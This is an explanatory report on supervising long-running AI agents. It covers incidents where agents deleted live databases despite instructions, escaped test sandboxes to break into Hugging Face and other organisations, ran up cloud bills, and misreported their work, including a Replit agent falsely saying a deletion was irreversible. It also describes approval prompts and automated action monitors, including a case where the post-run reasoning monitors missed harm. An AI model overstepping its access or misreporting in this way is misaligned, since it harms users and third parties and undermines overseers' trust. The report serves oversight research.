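# Supervised and unsupervised delegation to AI agents: how much oversight long-running work needs

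## What it means to supervise an agent or leave it unattended

AI agents are AI systems with tools that let them act, such as by running code, sending messages or spending money. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use that company's models, uses almost the same definition and notes that the field has not agreed on one. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next, an agent breaks an instruction into steps, carries them out and adjusts to what it finds, sometimes for hours. Whoever sets the task has to decide how closely to supervise it. They can approve every step, check in occasionally or only read the result at the end. Close supervision takes up time that delegation should save, but with less of it, mistakes and bills can grow unnoticed.

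For example, a small company might take bookings and payments through its website. The booking system depends on several dozen software libraries (packages of code that other people write and maintain), and many of the company's copies are years out of date. At six in the evening, the company's engineer asks an agent to upgrade them all, then goes home. The agent has access to the code, a test server (a copy of the booking system that no customer uses) and a paid cloud account, where it can rent machines to run its tests. It upgrades one library at a time, running the tests and repairing whatever broke before going on to the next.

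A run is one stretch of agent work, from the instruction to the point where the agent finishes or someone stops it. This run might last until two in the morning. The agent is a background agent because the engineer is doing something else in the meantime. A schedule or an event can also start a background agent with nobody present. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, a guide to building agents on the company's cloud platform, describes a project-manager agent that exists for weeks. It is idle most of the time and starts working when a nine o'clock alarm goes off, an email arrives or a code repository sends a signal. If the booking company set up its upgrades so that each new library version started a run, the engineer might not know that one had begun.

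The delegator is the person or organisation that gives the agent its task and permissions, here the company, acting through its engineer. The developer makes the model or the agent product. The deployer, here also the company, puts it to work in a business or service. If the company subscribed to a maintenance service that ran agents for many clients, the service would be the deployer and the company would still be the delegator. The European Union's AI Act similarly distinguishes a "provider", which develops a system, or has someone develop it, and brings it into use, from a "deployer", which uses it under its own authority (Baum and Laux, 2026, *Constitutive vs. Corrective*).

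### Three things that "autonomy" can mean

People call an agent autonomous because it can do a lot, because it is allowed to do a lot, or because nobody is watching it. In the example, each of these can change without the others changing.

An agent's skill, its permissions and its supervision can each change while the other two stay the same. Suppose the new version of the payment library handles refunds differently, and the tests fail. A weaker model tries a few repairs and gives up, while a stronger one rewrites the refund code and carries on. Both have the same access, and the engineer is asleep in both cases. If the stronger model loses the cloud account while the engineer sleeps, it is as skilled as before, but it has to run its tests slowly on the test server and cannot run up a bill. If it has the account back and the engineer stays at the desk with the agent's log open, its skill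 and permissions are the same as at the start, but the engineer will notice if the bill climbs at midnight.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly separates autonomy from capability and from the range of tools an agent holds. It treats autonomy as a design decision about how far the developer intends the agent to work without its user. An agent that does sums in the background all day with only a calculator has much autonomy but few powers, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has little autonomy. The paper names five levels of autonomy after the user's role. An operator plans and drives the work, a collaborator shares it, and a consultant gives advice when the agent asks. An approver hears from the agent only when it needs a sign-off or meets a blocker it cannot resolve, and an observer can read the logs and press an emergency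 off-switch.

These levels describe the role a product is designed to give a person, but how closely that person pays attention can vary. An engineer may be half asleep while using a product built for approvers, and three engineers may closely watch one built for observers. Attention therefore needs separate treatment here, beyond what Feng and colleagues give it.

Confusing the three leads to bad inferences. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability tests. A high score on such a test is evidence that the agent could finish the upgrade, but not that it should have access to the cloud account or that the engineer can leave it unattended.

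### Attended and unattended runs

A run is attended if someone can notice a problem during the run and stop it in time. Otherwise, it is unattended.

"In time" means before the harm has happened, or before it has grown past what the delegator would accept, so it depends on how quickly the harm develops. If a cloud bill rises by ten dollars an hour, the engineer has most of the evening to react. A command that wipes the test database takes effect in under a second, too fast to stop even for an engineer watching the screen. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the passenger can overrule its choice of route, but its emergency braking is over before anyone could intervene. A run is therefore attended with respect to some problems and unattended with respect to others. Calling a run attended without qualification is shorthand, and is fair only if the run is attended with respect to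 the problems that would cause serious harm.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for a person to oversee a system effectively. The overseer needs causal power, meaning they can take some action that would avert the harm. They need epistemic access, meaning they know enough to see the risk and pick that action. They need self-control, which a severely sleep-deprived person lacks and which a dull enough job can wear away in anyone. And they need fitting intentions, meaning they want to prevent the harm. The paper treats effectiveness as a matter of degree, so the conditions will not sort every run neatly into supervised or unattended, but they help with the difficult cases.

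If the agent asks permission before each command and the engineer, watching television, clicks "approve" forty times without reading, the engineer could stop a bad command but would not notice it. Baum and Laux would call the engineer a gate, because nothing happens without the click. They contrast this with a switch, a person who can redirect a process that would otherwise run without them. In their view, approving everything without judgment does not make someone an overseer, even though a gate seems to have more control than a switch. The run is also unattended by the definition above.

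A run is harder to classify when the engineer is asleep with an alarm set. Suppose the engineer's phone rings when spending passes fifty dollars. The run is attended with respect to spending if the engineer wakes, can reach the account and can shut off the machines before the bill grows too large. It is unattended for everything the alarm does not measure, including a repair that makes the booking system charge some customers twice. If the billing figures arrive six hours late or the phone is on silent, the run is unattended for spending too.

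Someone may also watch an agent closely and be unable to stop it. Sterz and colleagues do not count mere observers as supervisors, nor people whose stop button does not work. The engineer might be following the log from a train, in an app that shows progress but cannot halt the run. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, was briefly in that position when an agent began deleting her inbox and she had to run to the computer to stop it. Until the watcher can reach a control that works, the run is unattended. This may be worse than having no watcher, because the company believes that someone is in control. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns of this illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it.

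In the last case, a second model watches the first and blocks commands it classes as dangerous. *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, by Osmani, describes a feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a separate reviewer agent gives final approval when the coding agent reaches the limit of its permissions. If the second model blocks actions without asking a person, it is an automated action check, and the run stays unattended. If it wakes the engineer, it is an alarm and has the same strengths and gaps as other alarms. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a human activity that technology may support, and the second model fits best as that support. There is a fair argument for calling the run attended, because the second model can read every line at four in the morning, which no engineer will do, and Feng and colleagues allow the "user" in their scheme to be another AI. But if software counts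 as "someone", almost any run becomes attended once a vendor adds a filter, and the company can no longer tell from the word "attended" whether a person would have known about a problem.

An unattended run with a good automated check and no access to anything valuable may be far safer than an attended run with credentials for the live system.

### The four points at which oversight can act

The earliest point for oversight is before the run, when the delegator limits what the agent can reach, what it may spend and when it must stop and ask. The engineer could cap the cloud account at fifty dollars and withhold the password to the live booking system, and both limits would hold while everyone slept. The next point is before a single action, when the agent pauses and sends an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow that action. The engineer might require this for every rented machine,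 but the agent would then sit idle until somebody answered.

A person can also watch during the run, continuously or through planned check-ins, and intervene to correct, redirect or stop the agent. At nine o'clock the engineer might open the log, find that the agent has spent over an hour repairing a library the booking system no longer uses, and tell it to move on. Finally, a person can review the result after the run ends. In the morning the engineer reads the changes, makes a trial booking on the test server and decides whether the new version goes live.

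The morning review comes too late to prevent the cloud bill, which the company already owes, but it can still catch problems in the code because no customer has used the new version yet. Baum and Laux put a review that happens before the output takes effect in the same class as live monitoring, however many hours have passed. Their criterion is whether the correction can come before the consequence. A delegator planning an unattended run can therefore reduce the need for overnight monitoring by delaying more of the run's effects until after the morning review.

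*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the work of overseeing an agent has to happen before and after the run. Its example is an agent that handles the correspondence of the head of a research group, dozens of items an hour. If she reviews each action, she spends all day making single decisions and gains nothing by delegating. If she looks only at overall patterns, she is likely to miss the one reply that reveals unpublished work. So she should write down beforehand the rules, the values and when the agent must consult her, then inspect the logs afterwards and revise the instructions for the next round. The paper draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's older account of how people supervise automated machinery, which divides the job into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. According to the paper, monitoring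 is the hardest of these to do well for long periods, because attention drifts.

The argument is philosophical and includes no measurements. Its obvious weakness is that limits cover only what the delegator thought of, and inspection can find other problems only after the run. The paper acknowledges much of this. It presents advance limits as a complement to intervention during the run and lists the ways the scheme can fail, from a badly specified rule to an inspection that misses what went wrong.

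### Why the question has come up now

When an agent finished a task in three minutes, the person who had set it could simply wait. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it would take a human expert, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR staff member, put that length at about five hours for the leading model at the start of 2026. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By then, the newest models could finish software tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

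Such figures measure how long a task would take a human, and the agent may finish it in a night. The engineer who arrives in the morning then has to judge, before the first customers log on, changes that would have taken a person days to write. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026), a guide for software engineers, lists the human time needed to audit 24 hours of agent activity among the unsolved problems. A success rate of one half also means that, on tasks at the limit of a model's ability, a delegator who leaves the agent alone should expect it to fail about as often as it succeeds, and an error message may not mark the failures.

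One person can also run several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than a tenth of Codex users had three or more running at once at some point in a week, though about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two together. If the booking company's engineer has one agent working on the libraries, another redesigning the invoices and a third answering suppliers, each agent has its full skill and permissions, but the engineer has to divide their attention among all three.

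Most of this delegation so far happens in software, and most of the evidence comes from there. An unattended agent's mistakes are easier to catch and undo in software, which has automatic tests, spare copies of the system and a stored history of every change. The agent that writes to the suppliers has no test server and can't recall an email after sending it.

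## Harms and costs that nobody noticed in time

Most of what the public knows about accidents with AI agents comes from the people who had them, often writing within a day or two. It helps to ask the same questions of every account: what the agent could access, whether anyone was watching, how and how soon someone found the problem, how much the owner recovered, and who bore the loss.

### Three deletions

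In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for the online software industry, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent could write to the app's live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). After nine days of work, Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code, meaning that it should change nothing, but it deleted the database anyway. Lemkin was not watching at the time and, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a news story reposted on a university blog, found the data gone when he returned to the project.

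When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said that it had "panicked" and disregarded his directives, SFist (2025) reported. It also said, falsely, that nobody could undo the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. The blogger Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin ran the rollback against the agent's advice and got his data back. Lemkin lost some time, and he would have lost the data too if he had believed the agent. Replit's chief executive offered him a refund and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

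Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, lost more than 200 emails in February 2026, according to *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026). She had connected OpenClaw, an autonomous agent, to her inbox and instructed it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long run the software around it compacts older text into a shorter version. Compaction removed Yue's instructions, and the agent started deleting emails. She saw this happening and told the agent to stop several times, to no effect, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). She had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent to stop it. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). Yue lost the emails even though the detection delay, the time between the error and someone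 noticing it, was close to zero.

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent from the company Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database and its backups with a single command to Railway, the company that stored them. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the deletion a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* and said that some of his customers cannot operate without the service. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the deletion took about nine seconds and the disruption lasted 30 hours. The agent had been working in a test environment, but it could use an access token (a digital key) that also opened the live system. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*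 adds that Railway's system asked for no confirmation and kept the backups on the same storage volume as the data. PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand, and the rental firms went more than a day without a working system. Crane and Railway later said that the data was back.

The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so someone watching the log would have read about it only after it was over. A person who had to approve the command before it ran might have stopped it. By the definition in the previous section, all three runs were unattended with respect to the deletion, because Lemkin was away, Yue had no working control, and nobody at PocketOS would have had time to intervene.

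In each case the agent also had far more access than its task needed. Lemkin's freeze and Yue's request that the agent seek approval were only instructions in a conversation, and neither reduced the agent's access. Replit later separated its databases, which did reduce its agent's access.

### Bills that grow until someone sees them

In May 2026 someone gave an agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist computer network made up mostly of small rented servers. The network engineer Lan Tian documented the case in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). The agent rented five very large machines and supporting services, then ran its set-up script repeatedly, which duplicated all of them. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS eventually settled for $1,894 and absorbed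 the rest. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), people who discussed the case estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

A spending alert might not have helped much. AWS's billing figures can run up to 24 hours late, as InfoQ explains, and its budget alerts use the same figures. An alert set at fifty dollars could have reached the booking company's engineer after most of the money was spent. AWS's activity log records each machine rental within minutes, so an alert on that event would have reached the operator while the bill was still small.

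The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*, which draws on a Financial Times report, describes an Amazon project that used Claude to match author records with product listings. The project failed after going 860 per cent over budget, and nobody noticed for five months. Two smaller projects overran by about $541,000 and $134,000. Amazon said these were isolated examples from a company still learning to use the technology. The accounts describe a "deployment" of Claude but don't make clear whether the system had tools, so it may not have been an agent in the sense used here.

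The Amazon job still shows how a bill can grow unnoticed. Faulty ordinary code often crashes, and someone looks into it. A misconfigured job that keeps sending the same request to a model produces no error message, and the only sign of trouble is the invoice at the end of the month. If Amazon's $1.8 million accumulated evenly over five months, it came to about $12,000 a day. That is roughly double what the DN42 agent spent in its one day, but the total was about 275 times as large, mostly because nobody noticed for so long.

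A better-known story is weaker evidence. Two agents in a group of four reportedly spent eleven days asking each other for clarification, at a cost of $47,000, until the monthly invoice arrived. *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces the story to a single Medium blog post. A later write-up added a role for each of the four agents that the original post did not mention. The failure is plausible, but the amount rests on that one post.

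These bills differ from the deletions in how time affects the loss. Some losses fall at once. The whole harm happens at the moment of the error, and noticing it sooner helps only with the repair. Others grow with the detection delay. A simple formula covers both:

loss = L₀ + r × D

L₀ is the damage done at the moment of the error, r is the further loss per hour, and D is the detection delay in hours. If each deletion of Yue's emails counts as a separate error, nearly all the damage is in L₀. In the DN42 case, L₀ is close to zero, r averaged about $270 an hour, and D was about 24. That agent kept adding machines, so r probably rose through the day. If it did, noticing after 12 hours would have saved more than half of the money.

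The formula also assumes that someone stops the run as soon as they notice the problem, which does not always happen. And it leaves out repair time. PocketOS's 30 hours of disruption came mostly from searching for a way to restore the data, so a faster alarm would have shortened the disruption very little.

### Harm to outsiders

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them cybersecurity exercises in an environment meant to be closed off from the internet. The agents got out and searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers. They ran their own code on 41 servers, obtained internal passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

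OpenAI monitored these tests. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call traced it to a test run and advised that there was no need to stop it. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline and fixed the problems it had found. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again by another route. They were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face a day later.

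Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring detected it. OpenAI read the announcement and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. For about four days, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in, and OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible, although it had their records. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. According to OpenAI (2026), its agents also used other people's accounts on four further services.

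OpenAI concedes in its report that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. On 27 June the people on call noticed something and were able to stop it, but they misjudged how serious it was. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had causal power but not enough epistemic access. Hindsight makes the alert look clearer than it was, and the intrusion two weeks later used a different weakness. Still, the information was spread across several teams, and OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp its significance in early July.

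The news led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests, starting on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's instructions stated that the test was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew, and nobody was monitoring the logs in real time. In the worst case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data and, according to Anthropic's later assessment, deleted some records.

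The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found it. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. In August it found a fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no human turns. The only quick detection came from outside Anthropic. In one incident Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software library, and PyPI's automatic security system removed it after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

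Both companies had switched off safeguards that protect their released products, to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI later ran its product's automated action check on some of the records, and the check flagged many of the dangerous actions. Anthropic tried its newer monitors on its three original incidents. The live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but those that read a model's reasoning after the run missed the PyPI incident. The model had kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitors accepted that description. Anthropic has since added a check that blocks such an action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

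Whether a loss falls on the delegator or on someone else affects how people find out about it. A delegator who loses money or data will usually notice eventually, because the card charge arrives or the database is empty. When a stranger bears the loss, the delegator may get no sign of it, and the stranger may not know that an agent was involved. OpenAI understood what its agents had done at Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, and the organisations that Claude entered learned of it from Anthropic.

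The two distinctions cut across each other:

| | Loss to the delegator | Loss to others |
|---|---|---|
| **Falls at once** | Yue's emails; Lemkin's database, until he restored it | The bookings and payment records that PocketOS held for car-rental firms |
| **Grows with detection delay** | The DN42 cloud bill; Amazon's overrun | The intrusions at Hugging Face and at the organisations that Claude entered |

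### 290 reports of mishandled files

Single cases do not show what usually goes wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) draws on 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing files on a user's computer. GitHub, a site where programmers store code and report bugs, supplied 205 of the reports, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

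The study counts 158 of the reports as confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate an attack that would work, and 83 describe a weakness that nobody had shown to cause damage. The study traces the reports to three sources, and one report can have more than one. The model contributed to 168, usually by doing something the user had not asked for. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. In 28 reports, the agent had lost an instruction from its working memory, as Yue's agent did. The harness, the program that carries out the model's commands and is supposed to restrain it, contributed to 218. A common fault was a rule that blocked one way of reaching a file but left another open.

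User review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, so nobody was reviewing anything. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files (some reports had both problems). For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but the prompt does not show the script's contents. According to Zhong and colleagues, users turn prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of them in a session.

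The researchers also looked at what happened after the error in the 207 reports of confirmed harm or a working attack. Where a report showed when the user found out, 83% had noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. These figures almost certainly overstate how quickly people notice, because users don't report a missing file they haven't noticed. The 8% are in the data only because security researchers found the problem, typically a leaked password or key. Where the report gave the outcome, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent, 29% took real effort to repair, and 31% were easy to undo.

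Delegators often rely on the agent to tell them that something went wrong. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in another 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. Results were better in the experiment described in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026). Agents damaged a database 739 times and wrote a final report in 616 of those cases. In the other 123, they wrote none, nearly always because they had reached the step limit. An automatic scorer flagged 49 of the final reports for missing or denying the change, but the researchers read those and judged 23 accurate. The remaining 26 were about 4% of the final reports.

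Part of the gap comes from how the two studies gathered their cases. People are more likely to post about an agent that hid the damage than about one that admitted it, whereas the experiment counted every damaging trial. The experiment also passed any report that named what the agent had changed, so a report that said the agent had tidied up a table might pass even if the agent had emptied it. The researchers did not reread the reports that passed, so 4% is a minimum. In these trials, missing reports were far more common than false ones, and a delegator whose run ends without a report has reason to check the data first.

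### What incident reports cannot show

Incident counts depend on what their compilers choose to include. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records of events that came to light between 2022 and 2026 and separates actual harm from attacks that researchers have only demonstrated. The Replit deletion is in the first group. A crafted email that could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data is in the second, because nobody documented harm to a customer. Combining the groups would overstate the documented harm from agents, while omitting the second would hide dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

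The mix of causes also depends on which incidents a study collects. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) attributes 82 of its 199 incidents, or 41%, to untrusted instructions, text that an attacker plants for an agent to read and obey. Zhong and colleagues found such attacks in 21 of their 290 reports, or 7%. That gap is too large to be explained by changes in agents between the two studies. The first study was about security and the second drew mainly on users' bug reports, so neither percentage describes accidents in general.

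Coding agents account for 67 of the 199 incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, more than any other setting. This doesn't show that coding is the riskiest work for an agent, because programmers use agents heavily and have public places to report faults. An agent that sends a supplier the wrong order may leave no public trace. Of the cases here, only Yue's inbox is outside software and computing, so they provide little evidence of how often agents go wrong in other kinds of work or how long people take to notice.

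Automatic approval was involved in 80 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, about 28%. If 28% of all runs use automatic approval, the reports are no evidence that it is more dangerous than answering prompts. If only 5% do, they suggest a much higher risk. The actual share is unknown because almost nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. Any claim that attended runs are safer than unattended ones has the same problem.

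Anthropic's search is a rare exception. Its first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, about one in 23,500. That figure was too low because the search had missed a set of runs with internet access, including the one from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no further case of similar severity. Delegators cannot use these numbers as the odds of harm in ordinary overnight work, because the transcripts came from tests and training, and the four incidents came from exercises in which Anthropic had told the model to break into something. The scan also looked for signs of internet access, so it would not have found a wrong refund or a runaway bill.

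## Approving each action

An approval prompt might have saved PocketOS's database. The case for such prompts depends on four premises:

1. A person sees every risky action before the agent takes it.
2. The person understands what the action will do.
3. The person judges correctly whether to allow it.
4. The person keeps this up over hundreds of prompts.

Nearly all the evidence on these premises comes from software work, and much of it from companies that sell coding agents.

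### Actions that no person sees

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission most often in its Manual mode. Even then, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent can read files without asking. It asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

Users switch off many of the prompts that remain. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. About 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some shell commands in advance.

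Such rules can allow more than they seem to. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python program, including one it has just written. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had this rule.

If Claude Code asks about every file change and command, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away", according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The booking company's engineer, who leaves at six, might find in the morning that the agent had been waiting since ten past six for permission to run its first test. To get the upgrades done overnight, the engineer has to turn the prompts off or let something other than a person answer them.

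### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August 2026 article, the source of these figures, also describes an experiment on how well people judge the prompts they do see. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

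Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic's automated action check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers' detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The article does not list the dangerous commands, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how obvious the danger was.

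The testers also had little reason to be careful, because they were not guarding their own systems. An engineer whose customers' bookings were at risk would probably catch more than 13.6%. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the drop from 17% to 5%, since the stakes were just as low early in the session. But the article does not say whether the vendor placed the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

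Anthropic also compared the two methods in real work, where users did have something to lose. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

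That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, where the same mistake does more damage, so manual sessions might look worse even if people reviewed them well. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often ordinary runs go wrong.

### Why people approve without reading

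In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so this rate does not prove that people are careless. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's automated check lets through about 96% of the actions it reviews. The experiment is better evidence of inattention, because the right answer there was to refuse.

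The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for whole tasks, a much higher rate than for individual commands. A plan describes in ordinary words what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they wanted. It also usually arrives before the work starts, while they are still thinking about the task. A command appears while they are in the middle of something else, and they have to predict its effects.

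But the difference in vigilance is smaller than the gap between 39% and 3% suggests. People often reject a plan just because they want a better one, and many of the rejected plans would have done no harm. A person who approves a sound plan may also never see the bad command that the agent later uses to carry it out. The engineer could reasonably approve "Upgrade the payment library" without knowing that the agent will delete a table of test payments while doing it.

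Most products give the person little information for deciding whether to approve an action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Some products show only "Allow this action?" Even the full command may not be enough to judge the action, as with the set-up script in Zhong and colleagues' reports.

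People do better when prompts are short and readable. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through one day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, each described in plain language, and seven went beyond the task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. They also distinguished between actions, with 88% allowing an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% letting the agent post publicly that the user was travelling.

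Yan's participants had no more at stake than Anthropic's testers, so low stakes alone probably do not explain the 13.6%. But the two rates are not directly comparable. More than a third of Yan's prompts involved overreach, which gave people a reason to keep reading, while Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a session. Yan's participants also answered only 18 prompts, and some may have approved an extra action because they liked the idea.

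For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent. A third interviewee often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

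People also check some requests more closely than others. In the same survey, 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. This is sensible, but it depends on noticing at a glance that a request is unusual. Salerno and colleagues also warn software makers against treating repeated approval as a preference. A tool that learns from a tired user's clicks might start approving actions that the user never considered.

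Many developers who carefully review the code their agents write still approve some of the agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, in August and September 2026, about seven kinds of action, from running destructive commands to reading sensitive files. Overall, 64% of the developers often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

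Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This may be because experienced users rely more on watching the agent and interrupting it. They do turn on automatic approval more often.

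Wu and colleagues relied on developers' own reports, and approving a familiar, harmless action without much thought can be reasonable. Fewer developers often gave quick approval for reading sensitive files (21%) than for using the internet or connected tools (36%). But those who gave their agents more autonomy tended to look less closely at approval prompts. Only 20% of all respondents kept or audited a record of what their agents did, so many would have trouble finding a bad approval afterwards.

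Developers who inspect diffs, which show line by line what changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without checking them. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. A prompt that listed the files a command would delete might help in the same way, though their survey did not test one.

### How an automated action check works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company's check decides which actions to allow.

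Claude Code lets some actions through without a check. The agent can read and search files, and it can edit files inside the project because the user can review those edits later in the project's stored history. Actions that match a narrow rule written by the user also go ahead. Very broad rules, such as one allowing every command that begins with "python", do not apply in auto mode, since they would let the riskiest commands skip the check. Everything else goes through the check, including the remaining shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

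The check is a second model with its own instructions, and it receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the check to approve something. It also removes the results of earlier actions, because a file or web page might contain planted instructions. Without those results, if the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the check cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

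The second model compares the proposed action with a list of more than twenty kinds of action to block, including mass deletion, sending internal data outside, switching off logs and changing shared systems that the agent did not create. It then checks whether any exceptions apply and whether the user asked for the action. By default, it treats only the working folder and its linked online repositories as trusted, according to Anthropic's guide to configuring the feature.

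The model decides in up to two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the action, it considers the same input again and reasons before answering. In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic staff, the quick stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The 0.4% matters as much as the 89% detection rate, because a check that blocked everything would have a perfect detection rate.

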